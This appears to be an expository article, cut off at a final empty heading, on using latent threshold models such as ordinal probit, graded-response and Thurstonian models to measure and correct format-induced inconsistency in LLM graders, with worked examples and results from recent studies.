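# Recovering format-invariant preferences from AI graders with latent threshold models

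## What an AI grader reports and what a latent score means

An AI grader is a language model that scores, accepts or compares answers, most often those of other language models. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Its verdict depends partly on the format, meaning the form of reply that the prompt requests. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B, an openly downloadable model from Google, two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. When they asked the model to rate the sentences' similarity from 1 to 5, it answered 3. When they asked for a yes or no on whether the same two sentences were similar, it answered "No".

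A single underlying judgment could produce both replies, even though they look inconsistent. Suppose the pair is near the middle of a continuous scale of similarity. It would get a 3 on the rating scale, and a "No" if "Yes" requires a higher position. Latent threshold models formalize this idea by assuming that a grader's replies to an item depend on an unobserved number, the latent score, and that each format divides the scale at its own thresholds. From many replies, an analyst can try to estimate the scores separately from the thresholds.

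The explanation always works for a single sentence pair, because the analyst can put the cut for "Yes" wherever the replies require it. It becomes testable when the same cuts have to account for hundreds of items. If it passes that test, the latent score is format-invariant, meaning that an item keeps the same score, up to a stated transformation, whichever format produced the replies.

### Uses and formats

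Feldhus and colleagues list benchmark scoring, content moderation and reward modeling among the jobs that AI graders now do without a human in the loop. In benchmark scoring, a grader marks the outputs of several models and a developer compares their totals. In reward modeling, the grader's verdicts feed a training signal that makes some of a model's outputs more likely and others less likely. Developers also use graders to filter training data, keeping the top-scoring fraction of candidate answers and training a model on them. Format effects can mislead anyone who reads the benchmark results, and they can pass into the next model when the grader is used for filtering or rewards.

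*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared the main formats on the same 15,406 answers to about 4,000 prompts. In three of them, the grader judges one answer at a time, giving a yes/no verdict (accept or reject), a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. The other two use comparisons. In the anchored format, the grader compares each answer with one fixed reference answer to the same prompt. In the tournament format, it compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and an answer's score is its average win rate. Each comparison has five possible verdicts, from a strong win for one answer through a tie to a strong win for the other.

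Formats differ in how much detail they record. With yes/no verdicts, Gondara and colleagues found two or more answers tied for the top score in 77 to 78 percent of prompts, so a filter that must keep one answer per prompt mostly picks at random among the accepted ones. A 0–100 scale distinguishes far fewer than 101 levels in practice. The three graders in the study used only 33 to 37 of the values, and between 75 and almost 100 percent of their scores were multiples of five. By the study's measure, the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for the 1–5 rating. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable reply. The probabilities it assigns to possible replies can show finer distinctions.

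A grader's yes/no verdict and 0–100 score may reflect the same opinion at two resolutions, in which case the yes/no format only hides some of the order, and a latent threshold model can account for the lost detail. The problem is more serious if the two formats reflect different opinions, with the grader favoring answers in the yes/no format that it marks down on the 0–100 scale, because the model can't faithfully represent reversals that go beyond noise.

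### Latent score, threshold, noise and discrimination

Greene and Hensher (2009) explain the basic idea with film ratings in *Modeling Ordered Choices*, a survey of statistical models for ordered replies. A viewer's liking for a film varies continuously, but a ratings website accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a 5 covers everything from general enjoyment to wild enthusiasm. Four thresholds divide the continuous scale into five bands, one for each rating. The bands need not be equally wide, so the step from 1 to 2 may represent a larger or smaller change in liking than the step from 4 to 5.

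A yes/no format has one threshold and a 1–5 format has four. In a comparison, the reply depends instead on the gap between two answers' latent scores. If the format allows a tie or a "strong win", thresholds on that gap separate the possible replies.

Different graders can have different thresholds. In *AGORA*, a method for combining the ratings of several AI graders, Ahn (2026) describes a lenient grader as one with low thresholds and points out that the same raw rating from two graders can indicate different quality. Thresholds can also differ between formats, so one can treat Gemma answering on a 1–5 scale and Gemma answering yes or no as two graders with separate thresholds, and ask whether their answers reflect the same latent scores for the sentences.

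Noise is the variation in replies that the latent score and the thresholds do not explain. Some of an AI grader's noise comes from random sampling of its output, and more comes from prompt details that should not matter. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, set seven graders to produce deterministic outputs and introduced typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms into the instructions. Their model gives each version of the prompt its own thresholds but gives each answer one latent quality that all versions share.

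Discrimination describes how sharply replies respond to differences in the latent score. When it is high, a modest rise in the score reliably moves the reply to a higher category. When it is near zero, the replies hardly depend on the score, and Ahn's method gives the grader almost no weight. High thresholds and low discrimination can both cause a grader to reject good answers under a particular format. If thresholds and discrimination are both high, the grader rejects good answers consistently but still accepts the very best. If discrimination is low, it rejects good and bad answers almost haphazardly. An analyst can correct for high thresholds by estimating them, but can't recover information about the score that the replies don't contain.

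Thresholds are hard to estimate for categories that a grader seldom uses. Choi and colleagues give the example of two graders on the same five-point scale, one that uses all five values and one that answers only 3, 4 or 5. We can estimate four thresholds for the first grader but only two for the second. Because comparing their thresholds directly makes little sense, Choi and colleagues compare the latent scores of the answers instead.

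### Where the models come from

The idea of an unobserved scale behind human judgments is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting specimens and children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always prefer the same one, so Thurstone concluded that the observer's reaction to a specimen fluctuates around a most common value. He named the spread of that fluctuation the discriminal dispersion. The closer two specimens are on the scale, the more often the observer's preference reverses. The proportion of times that one specimen is preferred therefore gives the distance between them, in units of that spread.

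In the Thurstonian model, each option's value is drawn from a normal distribution, and the option with the higher value is chosen. The model is still used for comparisons, partly because people find it hard to use a numerical scale uniformly, as *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) explains for listening tests. Researchers now apply it to language models too. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses it to place a language model's educational preferences on a scale, based on its forced choices.

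Models for ratings developed separately. Greene and Hensher trace one line of this work to Bliss, who in 1934 related the share of aphids killed by a nicotine spray to its concentration. In 1957, Aitchison and Silvey extended this kind of analysis from two outcomes to several ordered ones, using the life stages of an insect. In 1964, Snell treated verbal grades such as "Excellent" and "Very Poor" as intervals on an underlying continuous scale. McKelvey and Zavoina combined these ideas in 1975 in what is now called the ordinal probit model. In their model, a latent variable depends on measured characteristics of a case plus normally distributed noise, and thresholds convert it into an ordered reply. They also analyzed individual replies, while most of their predecessors had used proportions within groups.

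The practice of giving each question its own discrimination comes from educational testing. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, extended models for answers marked right or wrong to answers with several ordered grades, and noted that the method also suited attitudes and preferences. This became the graded-response model, which Ahn, and separately Choi and colleagues, apply to AI graders. In a school test, the student has the latent score, and each question has a discrimination and thresholds. In AI grading, the answer being judged takes the student's place, and the grader, prompt or format takes the question's place.

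### Three strengths of format invariance

Format invariance can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. The weakest is that both formats put the items in the same order. A stronger meaning is that a single increasing function converts scores from one format into scores from the other. On one list of items without ties, these two meanings are equivalent, because some increasing function connects any two sets of scores that share an order. The second is more demanding when the same function has to work across prompts and for items outside the original list. For example, two formats may agree on the order of answers to every prompt and still need a different function for mathematics than for poetry.

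In the strongest version, scores from the two formats differ only in origin and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The ratios of gaps between scores are then also the same, so if A exceeds B by twice as much as B exceeds C in one format, it does in the other.

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt only requires that different formats rank those answers in the same order. Applying a single quality bar to answers from many prompts, and keeping that bar when the format changes, requires a single increasing function that converts scores from one format to another for every prompt. Averaging scores over a benchmark, or using them as a reward where the size of a difference matters, requires scores from different formats to be the same apart from their origin and unit.

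Comparing averages requires the strongest version because an increasing transformation of the scores can change which average is higher. Suppose one model's two answers have latent scores of 0 and 9, and another model's two answers both score 4. The first model has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If a second format in effect reports the square roots, the four answers stay in the same order, but the scores become 0 and 3 for the first model and 2 and 2 for the second. The second model now has the higher average, 2 against 1.5.

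Researchers have long disagreed about whether replies alone can establish the strongest version. Samejima held that the origin and unit of a latent scale are arbitrary, and that without an external criterion one can say that student A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, but not which lead is larger. Thurstone made gaps comparable by definition, by spacing his scale so that each specimen's fluctuations follow a normal distribution. He thought experiments could test this choice, since a wrong distribution should give conflicting distances for different specimens, but he admitted that he had no proof. For AI graders, the claim that two gaps on a latent scale are equal therefore depends on an assumed shape of the noise, unless something outside the replies supports it.

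Greene and Hensher quote an observation by the statistician Alan Agresti. If a three-category and a five-category question about political views both divide the same continuous scale, the estimated effects of age or income on that scale do not depend on the number of categories, so studies with different reply scales can be compared. This invariance makes latent models attractive for AI grading, but it follows from assuming a single scale. Fitting the model does not by itself show that a grader satisfies that assumption.

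### Fit, mechanism and correctness

Three easily confused claims about a latent score each need their own evidence: that the replies fit one, that the grader computes one internally, and that the score is correct.

A statistical model with one score per item fits well if it accounts for the replies in every format without systematic errors. Thurstone claimed no more than this for his scale. He called it "at best an artificial construct" and did not care whether the process behind it was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". Such a model can fit well even if the grader has no single internal score, for instance if the grader has learned two separate ways of judging that happen to agree. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the models they studied do compute a shared judgment, but that later, format-specific stages distort it. A single score could fit such a grader's replies badly even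 though the score exists inside it.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates a preference shared by a panel of AI graders and uses the true labels only afterwards, to evaluate the result. This separation is sensible because graders can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish correctness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far consistency and correctness can diverge. It tested seven graders on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using some edits that left the substance alone and others that changed it, as confirmed by human annotators. With the graders set to a comparable level of consistency, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed them.

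Chen and colleagues compare a consistent but insensitive grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Their experiment varied the text, not the reply format, but the same reasoning applies to format. A grader that gave every answer the same latent score would be perfectly format-invariant and useless. Choi and colleagues account for this by first checking whether a grader is consistent, then comparing it with human ratings only if it passes.

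### Two routes to the score

The statistical approach uses only the grader's replies, so it works with any grader, including commercial models whose internals are closed. An analyst collects judgments, fits a threshold or comparison model, and estimates the latent scores. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) shows that the same family of models can cover different formats. It applies a graded-response model to ratings and a Thurstonian model to graded choices, to avoid mistaking quirks of scoring for real differences in response. The paper studies personality-style questionnaires rather than grading, and using one family of models does not by itself put two formats on the same scale. To do that, the analyst needs the grader to judge some of the same items in more than one format.

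The internal route is to look for the judgment inside the grader before it becomes a reply. One tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a judgment from the grader's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted ratings on 5- and 10-point scales often tied, while probes recovered finer information about quality that the output probabilities did not contain. Feldhus and colleagues traced a shared component, which they call the Latent Evaluator, in five open-weight models, but transferring its activity from one format to another often failed to change the verdict.

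This route requires access to activations, so it works only for models whose weights the analyst holds. But it can provide evidence about how the grader reaches its verdicts that replies alone cannot. If a signal inside the grader tracks the latent score estimated from its replies, and altering that signal shifts the verdict in every format, that is reason to think the grader computes something like the score.

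## Measuring how much a grader's answers change with the format

Before fitting a latent score, an analyst needs to know how much a grader's answers change when only the format changes. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models the statement that one business model was better than another. They asked for a yes or no, a rating on a five-point scale, or a probability from 0 to 100, and repeated each request 20 times. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" in the yes-or-no format but leaned toward agreeing in the other two, while o4-mini was fairly consistent.

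A strict threshold for "Yes" could explain GPT-4o-mini's replies, and also Gemma's replies about the boy and the lake. To test that explanation, the analyst needs many items and a measure of how much the replies vary when the format stays the same.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the grader judges every item in every format, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. If each format had its own items, a difference in average score could come from the items instead of the format. Gondara and colleagues opened their three single-answer prompts with the same text, which asked the grader to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and changed only the last line. The two comparison formats had to present two answers, so for those they used a parallel prompt with the same four criteria.

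Seemingly minor departures from this rule can matter. When Camuffo and colleagues had models score a business plan on ten criteria, GPT-4o's scores for the structure of the summary differed by about 15 points out of 100 depending on whether it scored the criteria one at a time or all together.

Changing the format also changes the wording, which can change verdicts by itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning and reply format, and found that the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. An analyst who uses one prompt per format can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the wording. Using several paraphrases of each format helps. When the reply is a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five paraphrases, with 20 calls for each and at least two models.

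The repeated calls measure random variation. Yagubyan found that setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. At the default setting, 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's choices between two answers differed from its own majority verdict on the same pair. At zero, 7.9 percent still did, probably because of rounding and the way the provider batches requests. Averaged over two graders at the default setting, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6 percent of the time, and it took 11 calls to reach 95 percent.

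In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) measured how well GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. GPT-4's alpha was 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human annotators.

### Reversed scales and the repeat baseline

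A rating scale can be reversed without changing its meaning. If "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent" and the other labels are reversed too, a grader that goes by the labels should express the same judgment with the reversed number. To compare the reversed ratings with the originals, the analyst first converts them back by subtracting each from the sum of the scale's lowest and highest values, which is 6 on a 1–5 scale.

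Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven graders on five benchmarks. They also ran the original rubric a second time. Their measure of the reversal effect is

deficit = (agreement between two runs of the original rubric) − (agreement between the original and reversed rubrics),

where agreement means the share of items that get exactly the same rating. The baseline changed the conclusions. On a benchmark of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave matching ratings under the two rubrics 80.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9 percent of the time, so the two look equally robust. But Gemma reproduced 97.7 percent of its own ratings when nothing changed, against 86.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Reversal therefore cost Gemma 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4 only 4. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was noise that had nothing to do with the direction of the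 scale.

The deficit exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, although all the graders ran at temperature zero. Reversed rubrics might be harder to follow, which would make the replies noisier even if the numbers had no influence on them. To test this, Kim and colleagues repeated both rubrics with GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings matched 90 percent of the time when the original rubric was repeated and 87 percent when the reversed one was, but only 65 percent of the time between the two rubrics.

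Exact agreement treats a rating that moves from 4 to 5 the same as one that moves from 1 to 5. It also can't distinguish a uniform shift in ratings from a change in how the grader ranks the answers. A grader that favors high numbers would be too generous under the original rubric and too harsh under the reversed one. Separate thresholds for each rubric could account for that bias, but not for a change in which answers the grader prefers.

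Averaging the two directions is an easy partial remedy. It brought ratings closer to human ones in 13 of the 14 combinations that Kim and colleagues tested on graded human ratings. The improvements were small, and some of them may have come from reduced noise, since averaging any two runs would remove some.

### Ties and effective levels

The tie probability is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a grader gives score *k* to a share *p*ₖ of the answers, then

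tie probability = Σ *p*ₖ², and effective number of levels = 1 / Σ *p*ₖ².

Suppose a grader on a 0–100 scale gives half of all answers an 80, a quarter an 85 and a quarter a 90. The probability that two randomly chosen answers tie is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so the scale works like one with 1/0.375 ≈ 2.7 equally used levels. Gondara and colleagues estimate 7 to 12 levels for the 0–100 scale, a range that combines two definitions. The tie-based definition gives 7 to 10, and a second, based on Shannon entropy, gives more weight to rarely used values and yields 9 to 12.

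Counting the distinct values a grader uses is less reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 37 values, but four of them (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70 percent of its scores. The count also depends on sample size. In random thirds of the data, it fell to about 28, while the effective number of levels stayed at 7.

Format explained 97 percent of the variation in tie probability across the 15 combinations of format and grader, while the choice of grader explained less than half a percent. Format has such a large effect partly because a yes/no format can't have a tie probability below one half, and partly because of greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a grader that would accept one answer with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.95 outputs "ACCEPT" for both. Repeated sampling, or an expected score computed from the probabilities, would distinguish the two answers.

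Tie measures don't show whether a grader's distinctions are good. The tournament format had the highest number of effective levels, 14 to 28, and left the top score tied in only 4 to 10 percent of prompts, but its scores agreed less with the study's reference scores than the 0–100 ratings did.

### Why tau-b flatters a yes/no format

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both orderings rank the same way, and subtracts those they rank in opposite ways. Tau-a divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau-b divides it by a smaller number when there are ties:

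tau-a = (*C* − *D*) / *n*₀

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*n*₀ − *n*₁)(*n*₀ − *n*₂))

Here *C* and *D* are the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, *n*₀ is the number of all pairs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the grader's scores and in the reference.

Suppose the true order of three answers, from best to worst, is *a*, *b*, *c*, and a yes/no grader accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. The grader orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or about 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. But a filter that keeps only one answer must pick between *a* and *b* at random, so it keeps the best one only half the time.

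Tau-a is the fairer measure here because it equals the average result of breaking ties at random. Half the time the filter gets the correct order, for which tau is 1, and half the time it gets *b*, *a*, *c*, for which tau is 1/3, so the average is 2/3. Tau-b raises the grader's score for tying a pair that the filter must rank anyway.

Even tau-a doesn't show where the tie falls. If the grader had accepted only *a*, both values of tau would be the same as before, but the filter would keep the best answer every time. Someone who only needs the best answer should therefore also measure how often the top-scoring answer is the reference's top answer.

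In Gondara and colleagues' data, the ranking of formats reversed depending on which of these measures was used. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reference is a set of GPT-4 scores that came with the dataset, so the last three columns measure agreement with another AI grader, not correctness. Picking answers at random would match the reference's top choice 36 percent of the time.

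| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top answer matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2.0 | 78% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 51% |
| 1–5 rating | 4.2 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58% |
| 0–100 score | 7.0 | 45% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 61% |
| Anchored comparison | 2.7 | 23% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Tournament | 13.8 | 5% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

The yes/no format is the best of the five by tau-b and the worst by tau-a. A second grader, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results. The third, Nemotron-3-Nano, agreed less with the reference in every format.

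### Order effects in comparisons

When a grader compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. To measure this, Gondara and colleagues had each grader judge 500 anchored comparisons in both orders. They coded a verdict as +2 for a strong win by the first answer, 0 for a tie and −2 for a strong win by the second. With the candidate answer first, the verdict is *q* + *b*, where *q* is the preference for the candidate and *b* is the bias toward the first position. With the candidate second, the verdict is −*q* + *b*, because swapping the answers changes the sign of *q* but not of *b*. Half the sum of the two verdicts gives *b*, and half the difference gives *q*.

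If the grader slightly prefers the candidate when it comes first (+1) and declares a tie when it comes second (0), then *q* and *b* are both 0.5. This calculation assumes equal steps between verdicts, an assumption that threshold models are designed to avoid.

On the same inputs, DeepSeek and Qwen favored the second position by 0.33, while Nemotron favored the first by 0.89. A simpler test, in which the grader compares an answer with itself, gave consistent results. DeepSeek and Qwen declared a tie at least 95 percent of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42 percent of the time and usually preferred the first copy.

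This bias accounts for some of the tournament's poor results. The study ran each pair only once and always put the earlier-listed answer first. Among prompts with four answers, DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 45 percent of the time and Nemotron picked the first-listed one 68 percent of the time. Chance would give 25 percent, and the listing order was almost unrelated to quality. A tournament that balanced the two orders might do considerably better.

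An analyst has to track the source of each answer as well as the order of the answers. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, so a preference for its own writing could explain some of that result.

### Moving between rating scales

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) was one of the first papers to compare reply scales directly. Five graders, mostly small open models, rated 1,000 texts on each of four criteria, such as harmlessness and factuality. They used four scales: 1–5, 1–10, five steps from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes/no. Agreement was higher between ratings on the two numerical scales than between ratings on the 1–5 scale and the verbal one. It was poor between yes/no and 1–10 ratings on every criterion.

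A smaller test on harmlessness lets us compare these differences with the repeat baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's repeated replies had an alpha of 0.96 on the 1–10 scale and 0.88 for yes/no. Alpha was 0.94 between the 1–5 and 1–10 scales, hardly lower than for repeats on one scale, but 0.79 between yes/no and the 1–10 scale. The contrast was far greater for Llama-2 7B at a low temperature. Its repeated replies were almost identical, with alphas of 0.997 and 0.957, but alpha between the two formats was only 0.21, a gap too large for random variation to explain.

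Misplaced thresholds might explain some of the apparent inconsistency between formats. Lee and colleagues compared yes/no answers with 1–10 ratings by splitting the ratings into two groups. A grader that answers "Yes" only to texts it would rate 9 or above looks inconsistent if the analyst splits the scale in the middle.

A scale's range can also change without changing how many distinctions it allows. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score 5,497 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three scales. They rescaled the scores to a common range and computed an intraclass correlation, which falls when the order of the items changes or when one scale gives uniformly higher scores. Averaged over the models, the correlation was about 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic and 0.96 for moral choices, but 0.74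 for open-ended answers to questions. Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation on that last task, 0.48. The models ran at temperature 1, so sampling noise also lowered these figures.

The same study asked 12 graduate students to score 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.85, followed by 0.84 for 0–100 and 0.81 for 0–10. The order varied by task, and agreement on the open-ended questions was highest on the 0–10 scale. Li and colleagues therefore advise checking the scale for each task.

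Another common measure is the mean shift, the change in average score after conversion to a common range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, computed it for every combination of ten recent models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. When only the scale changed, the average score moved by 0.06 points on a 1–7 scale for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest shift in any one case was 0.93 points.

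Most of the effect on toxicity came from a scale that ran from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the average shift fell to 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that graders treated its zero as "neutral" rather than as halfway to the most toxic. Prompts that explained what each value meant reduced the problem. On the other scales, format had little effect on these short, fairly simple judgments.

The mean shift can be zero even when every score changes, if half the scores go up by a point and half go down. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore also report the average size of the error on each item, ignoring its direction. A large mean shift can still leave the ranking unchanged if all the scores move by the same amount. Converting every scale to 1–7 assumes that the steps on each scale are equally wide.

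Their other experiment shows that a grader's threshold can move while its accuracy stays almost the same. The same ten models were given the right answers to difficult exam questions and marked other answers as correct or incorrect. Their accuracy averaged 96.5 percent and barely changed with longer prompts. But the graders became stricter, and the share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81 percent with the shortest prompts to 52 percent with the longest.

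### Ratings that conflict with choices

A grader can also rate one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 10,800 pairs of answers, using a 1–5 rating scale. Ratings and comparisons conflicted in 23 percent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

These figures overstate how often graders reverse themselves, because the definition of a conflict includes ties. If two answers both get a 4 and the grader then prefers one of them, the pair counts as a conflict. With ratings spread evenly over five levels, two unrelated answers would tie one time in five, so ties alone could produce a conflict rate close to the lowest one reported. A tie in the comparison also counts as a conflict if the ratings differ. Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both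 orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed, so a grader with a strong position bias produces many of these ties.

Finer scales consistently lowered the conflict rate, which suggests that lost detail causes some of the conflicts. The study's own scoring method, which combines a 100-point scale with expected scores, cut the rate for Llama-3.1-70B from 23 to 15 percent. Counting strict reversals separately from ties would show how many of the remaining conflicts a single latent score can't explain.

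Comparisons can also conflict. A grader that follows a single score without noise and prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* must also prefer *x* to *z*. Depending on the grader, between 7 and 32 percent of the groups of four answers in the study broke this rule or the matching rule for ties. Most violations involved ties, such as judging *x* equal to *y* and *y* equal to *z*, but *x* better than *z*. Thresholds can produce that pattern if the gaps between *x* and *y* and between *y* and *z* are each too small for the grader to report, but the gap between *x* and *z* is large enough. Deciding whether the other violations are more than noise requires a formal test of a shared score.

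Yagubyan tested two OpenAI models on 29 questions, each with two answers that were deliberately close in quality. The models compared each pair 50 times and rated each answer separately 50 times. Their choices differed from the majority choice in 13.6 percent of calls on average, and in more than 20 percent for about a quarter of the questions. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, less than the roughly 0.6 points by which single ratings typically varied from call to call.

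Yagubyan calls this a paradox because the graders keep naming winners when their ratings are almost the same. Under a Thurstonian model, we would expect this for answers with close latent scores, and asking the grader which answer is better encourages it to name one.

Stable choices between equally rated answers are harder to explain. One model never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and the other never did on 10. If the ratings on those questions were also nearly equal, the comparison must have revealed a difference that the ratings missed. The ratings may have missed it because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and two noticeably different answers can both belong in the top category.

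People's difficulty with numerical scales doesn't imply that an AI grader's relative preferences are more reliable than its absolute ratings. Lee and colleagues' study doesn't test this, because its graders rated one answer at a time and never chose between two. Gondara and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for agreement with the reference. Measured by tau-a, both comparison formats agreed with the reference less than the 0–100 score did for all three graders, although uncorrected position bias contributed to the difference.

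### Effects on models trained with the scores

Gondara and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format affects a model trained on the selected answers. Using DeepSeek's scores, they kept the top answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the best 10, 25 or 50 percent of those. They did this for all five formats and added two baselines, one that chose answers at random and one that chose them by length. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, three times on each of these 21 selections and three times on the full dataset, producing 66 models. Four other graders then compared the models' answers with strong reference answers on 300 new prompts.

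Filtering the prompts helped. When half were kept, models trained on answers chosen by 1–5 ratings had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on randomly chosen answers, depending on which grader evaluated them. Adjusting for length and formatting hardly changed the advantage.

The study could not, however, detect any ranking of the formats. No format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluating graders. The yes/no format came out below the 1–5 rating in all 12 comparisons (four graders at three selection rates) and below the 0–100 score in 11 of 12, but most of these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Its confidence intervals ruled out only differences larger than 6 to 11 points, so a modest disadvantage for yes/no verdicts is quite possible.

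The results were similar even though the formats selected mostly different training data. When the filter kept 10 percent of the prompts, the selections from two formats shared on average 2 percent of their combined examples, and at 50 percent they shared 15 percent. Many different selections were apparently good enough to beat random ones. However, DeepSeek made all of these selections, and the study did not train a model on the choices of Nemotron, whose comparisons depended mostly on position.

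## How threshold models turn a latent score into an answer

A threshold model generates an answer by adding random noise to an item's latent score, then outputting the category in which the result falls. The models below differ mainly in the shape of the noise, how they place the thresholds, and whether they add noise to one answer or two.

### Ratings and yes/no verdicts

Let θ be the latent score and ε the noise, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On a 1–5 scale, let τₖ be the threshold at which rating *k* begins. The grader gives a rating of *k* or higher when θ + ε exceeds τₖ, so

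P(rating ≥ *k*) = Φ((θ − τₖ) / σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The probability of exactly *k* is the difference between two neighboring values:

P(rating = *k*) = Φ((θ − τₖ) / σ) − Φ((θ − τₖ₊₁) / σ).

For the lowest rating the first term is 1, and for the highest the second term is 0. This is the ordinal probit model.

Suppose an answer has a latent score of 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of a 3 or higher is Φ(0.9) = 0.82 and the probability of a 4 or higher is Φ(−0.1) = 0.46, so the probability of a 3 is 0.36. Ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of about 0.03, 0.16, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.14. A 3 is the most likely rating, and the expected score is about 3.4.

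If the yes/no threshold is 0.8, the grader answers "Yes" with probability Φ(0.4 − 0.8) = Φ(−0.4), or 34 percent. The most likely replies to this item are therefore a 3 and a "No", the same combination Gemma gave for the boy and the lake.

The probability of each reply depends only on the distances between the score and the thresholds, measured in units of the noise scale σ. Adding 10 to the score and every threshold leaves these probabilities unchanged, as does doubling the score, the thresholds and σ. The analyst therefore has to fix an origin and a unit by convention, for instance by setting σ to 1, or by giving the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

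### Discrimination

The graded-response model replaces normal noise with logistic noise, which has a similar bell shape, and lets its spread vary from one item, grader or prompt to another. Choi and colleagues derive it by giving the noise a scale of 1/α, which leads to

P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))),

where βₖ is the threshold and α the discrimination. The variance of the noise is π²/(3α²), so doubling the discrimination halves the standard deviation. Discrimination is simply the inverse of noise, and an ordinal probit with a free σ for each format is almost the same model.

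All the thresholds of one item share the same discrimination, or slope, as *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026) notes in a medical application. If each threshold had its own slope, two of the curves would cross, and the category between them would have a negative probability at some scores. With only two categories, the model reduces to the two-parameter logistic model.

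Ahn writes αθ − βₖ where Choi and colleagues write α(θ − βₖ). The curves are the same, but Ahn's thresholds are α times those of Choi and colleagues, so published thresholds need converting before they are compared. Ahn's form easily describes a grader that ignores quality and rates nearly everything 3, using a discrimination near zero and thresholds that favor the middle category. In Choi and colleagues' form, a discrimination near zero pushes every P(rating ≥ *k*) toward one half, which puts most ratings at 1 or 5, unless the thresholds are enormous. A prior that keeps thresholds small therefore makes this form fit such a grader badly.

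Ahn also shows how much each grader contributes to an estimated score. A grader's weight is approximately the square of its discrimination, α², times a factor that depends on where the item lies relative to the grader's thresholds. Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the weight, other things equal. A yes/no verdict with a threshold of 0.8 reveals little about answers at −2 or 3, because nearly all answers at a given one of those scores get the same verdict.

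### Comparisons and ties

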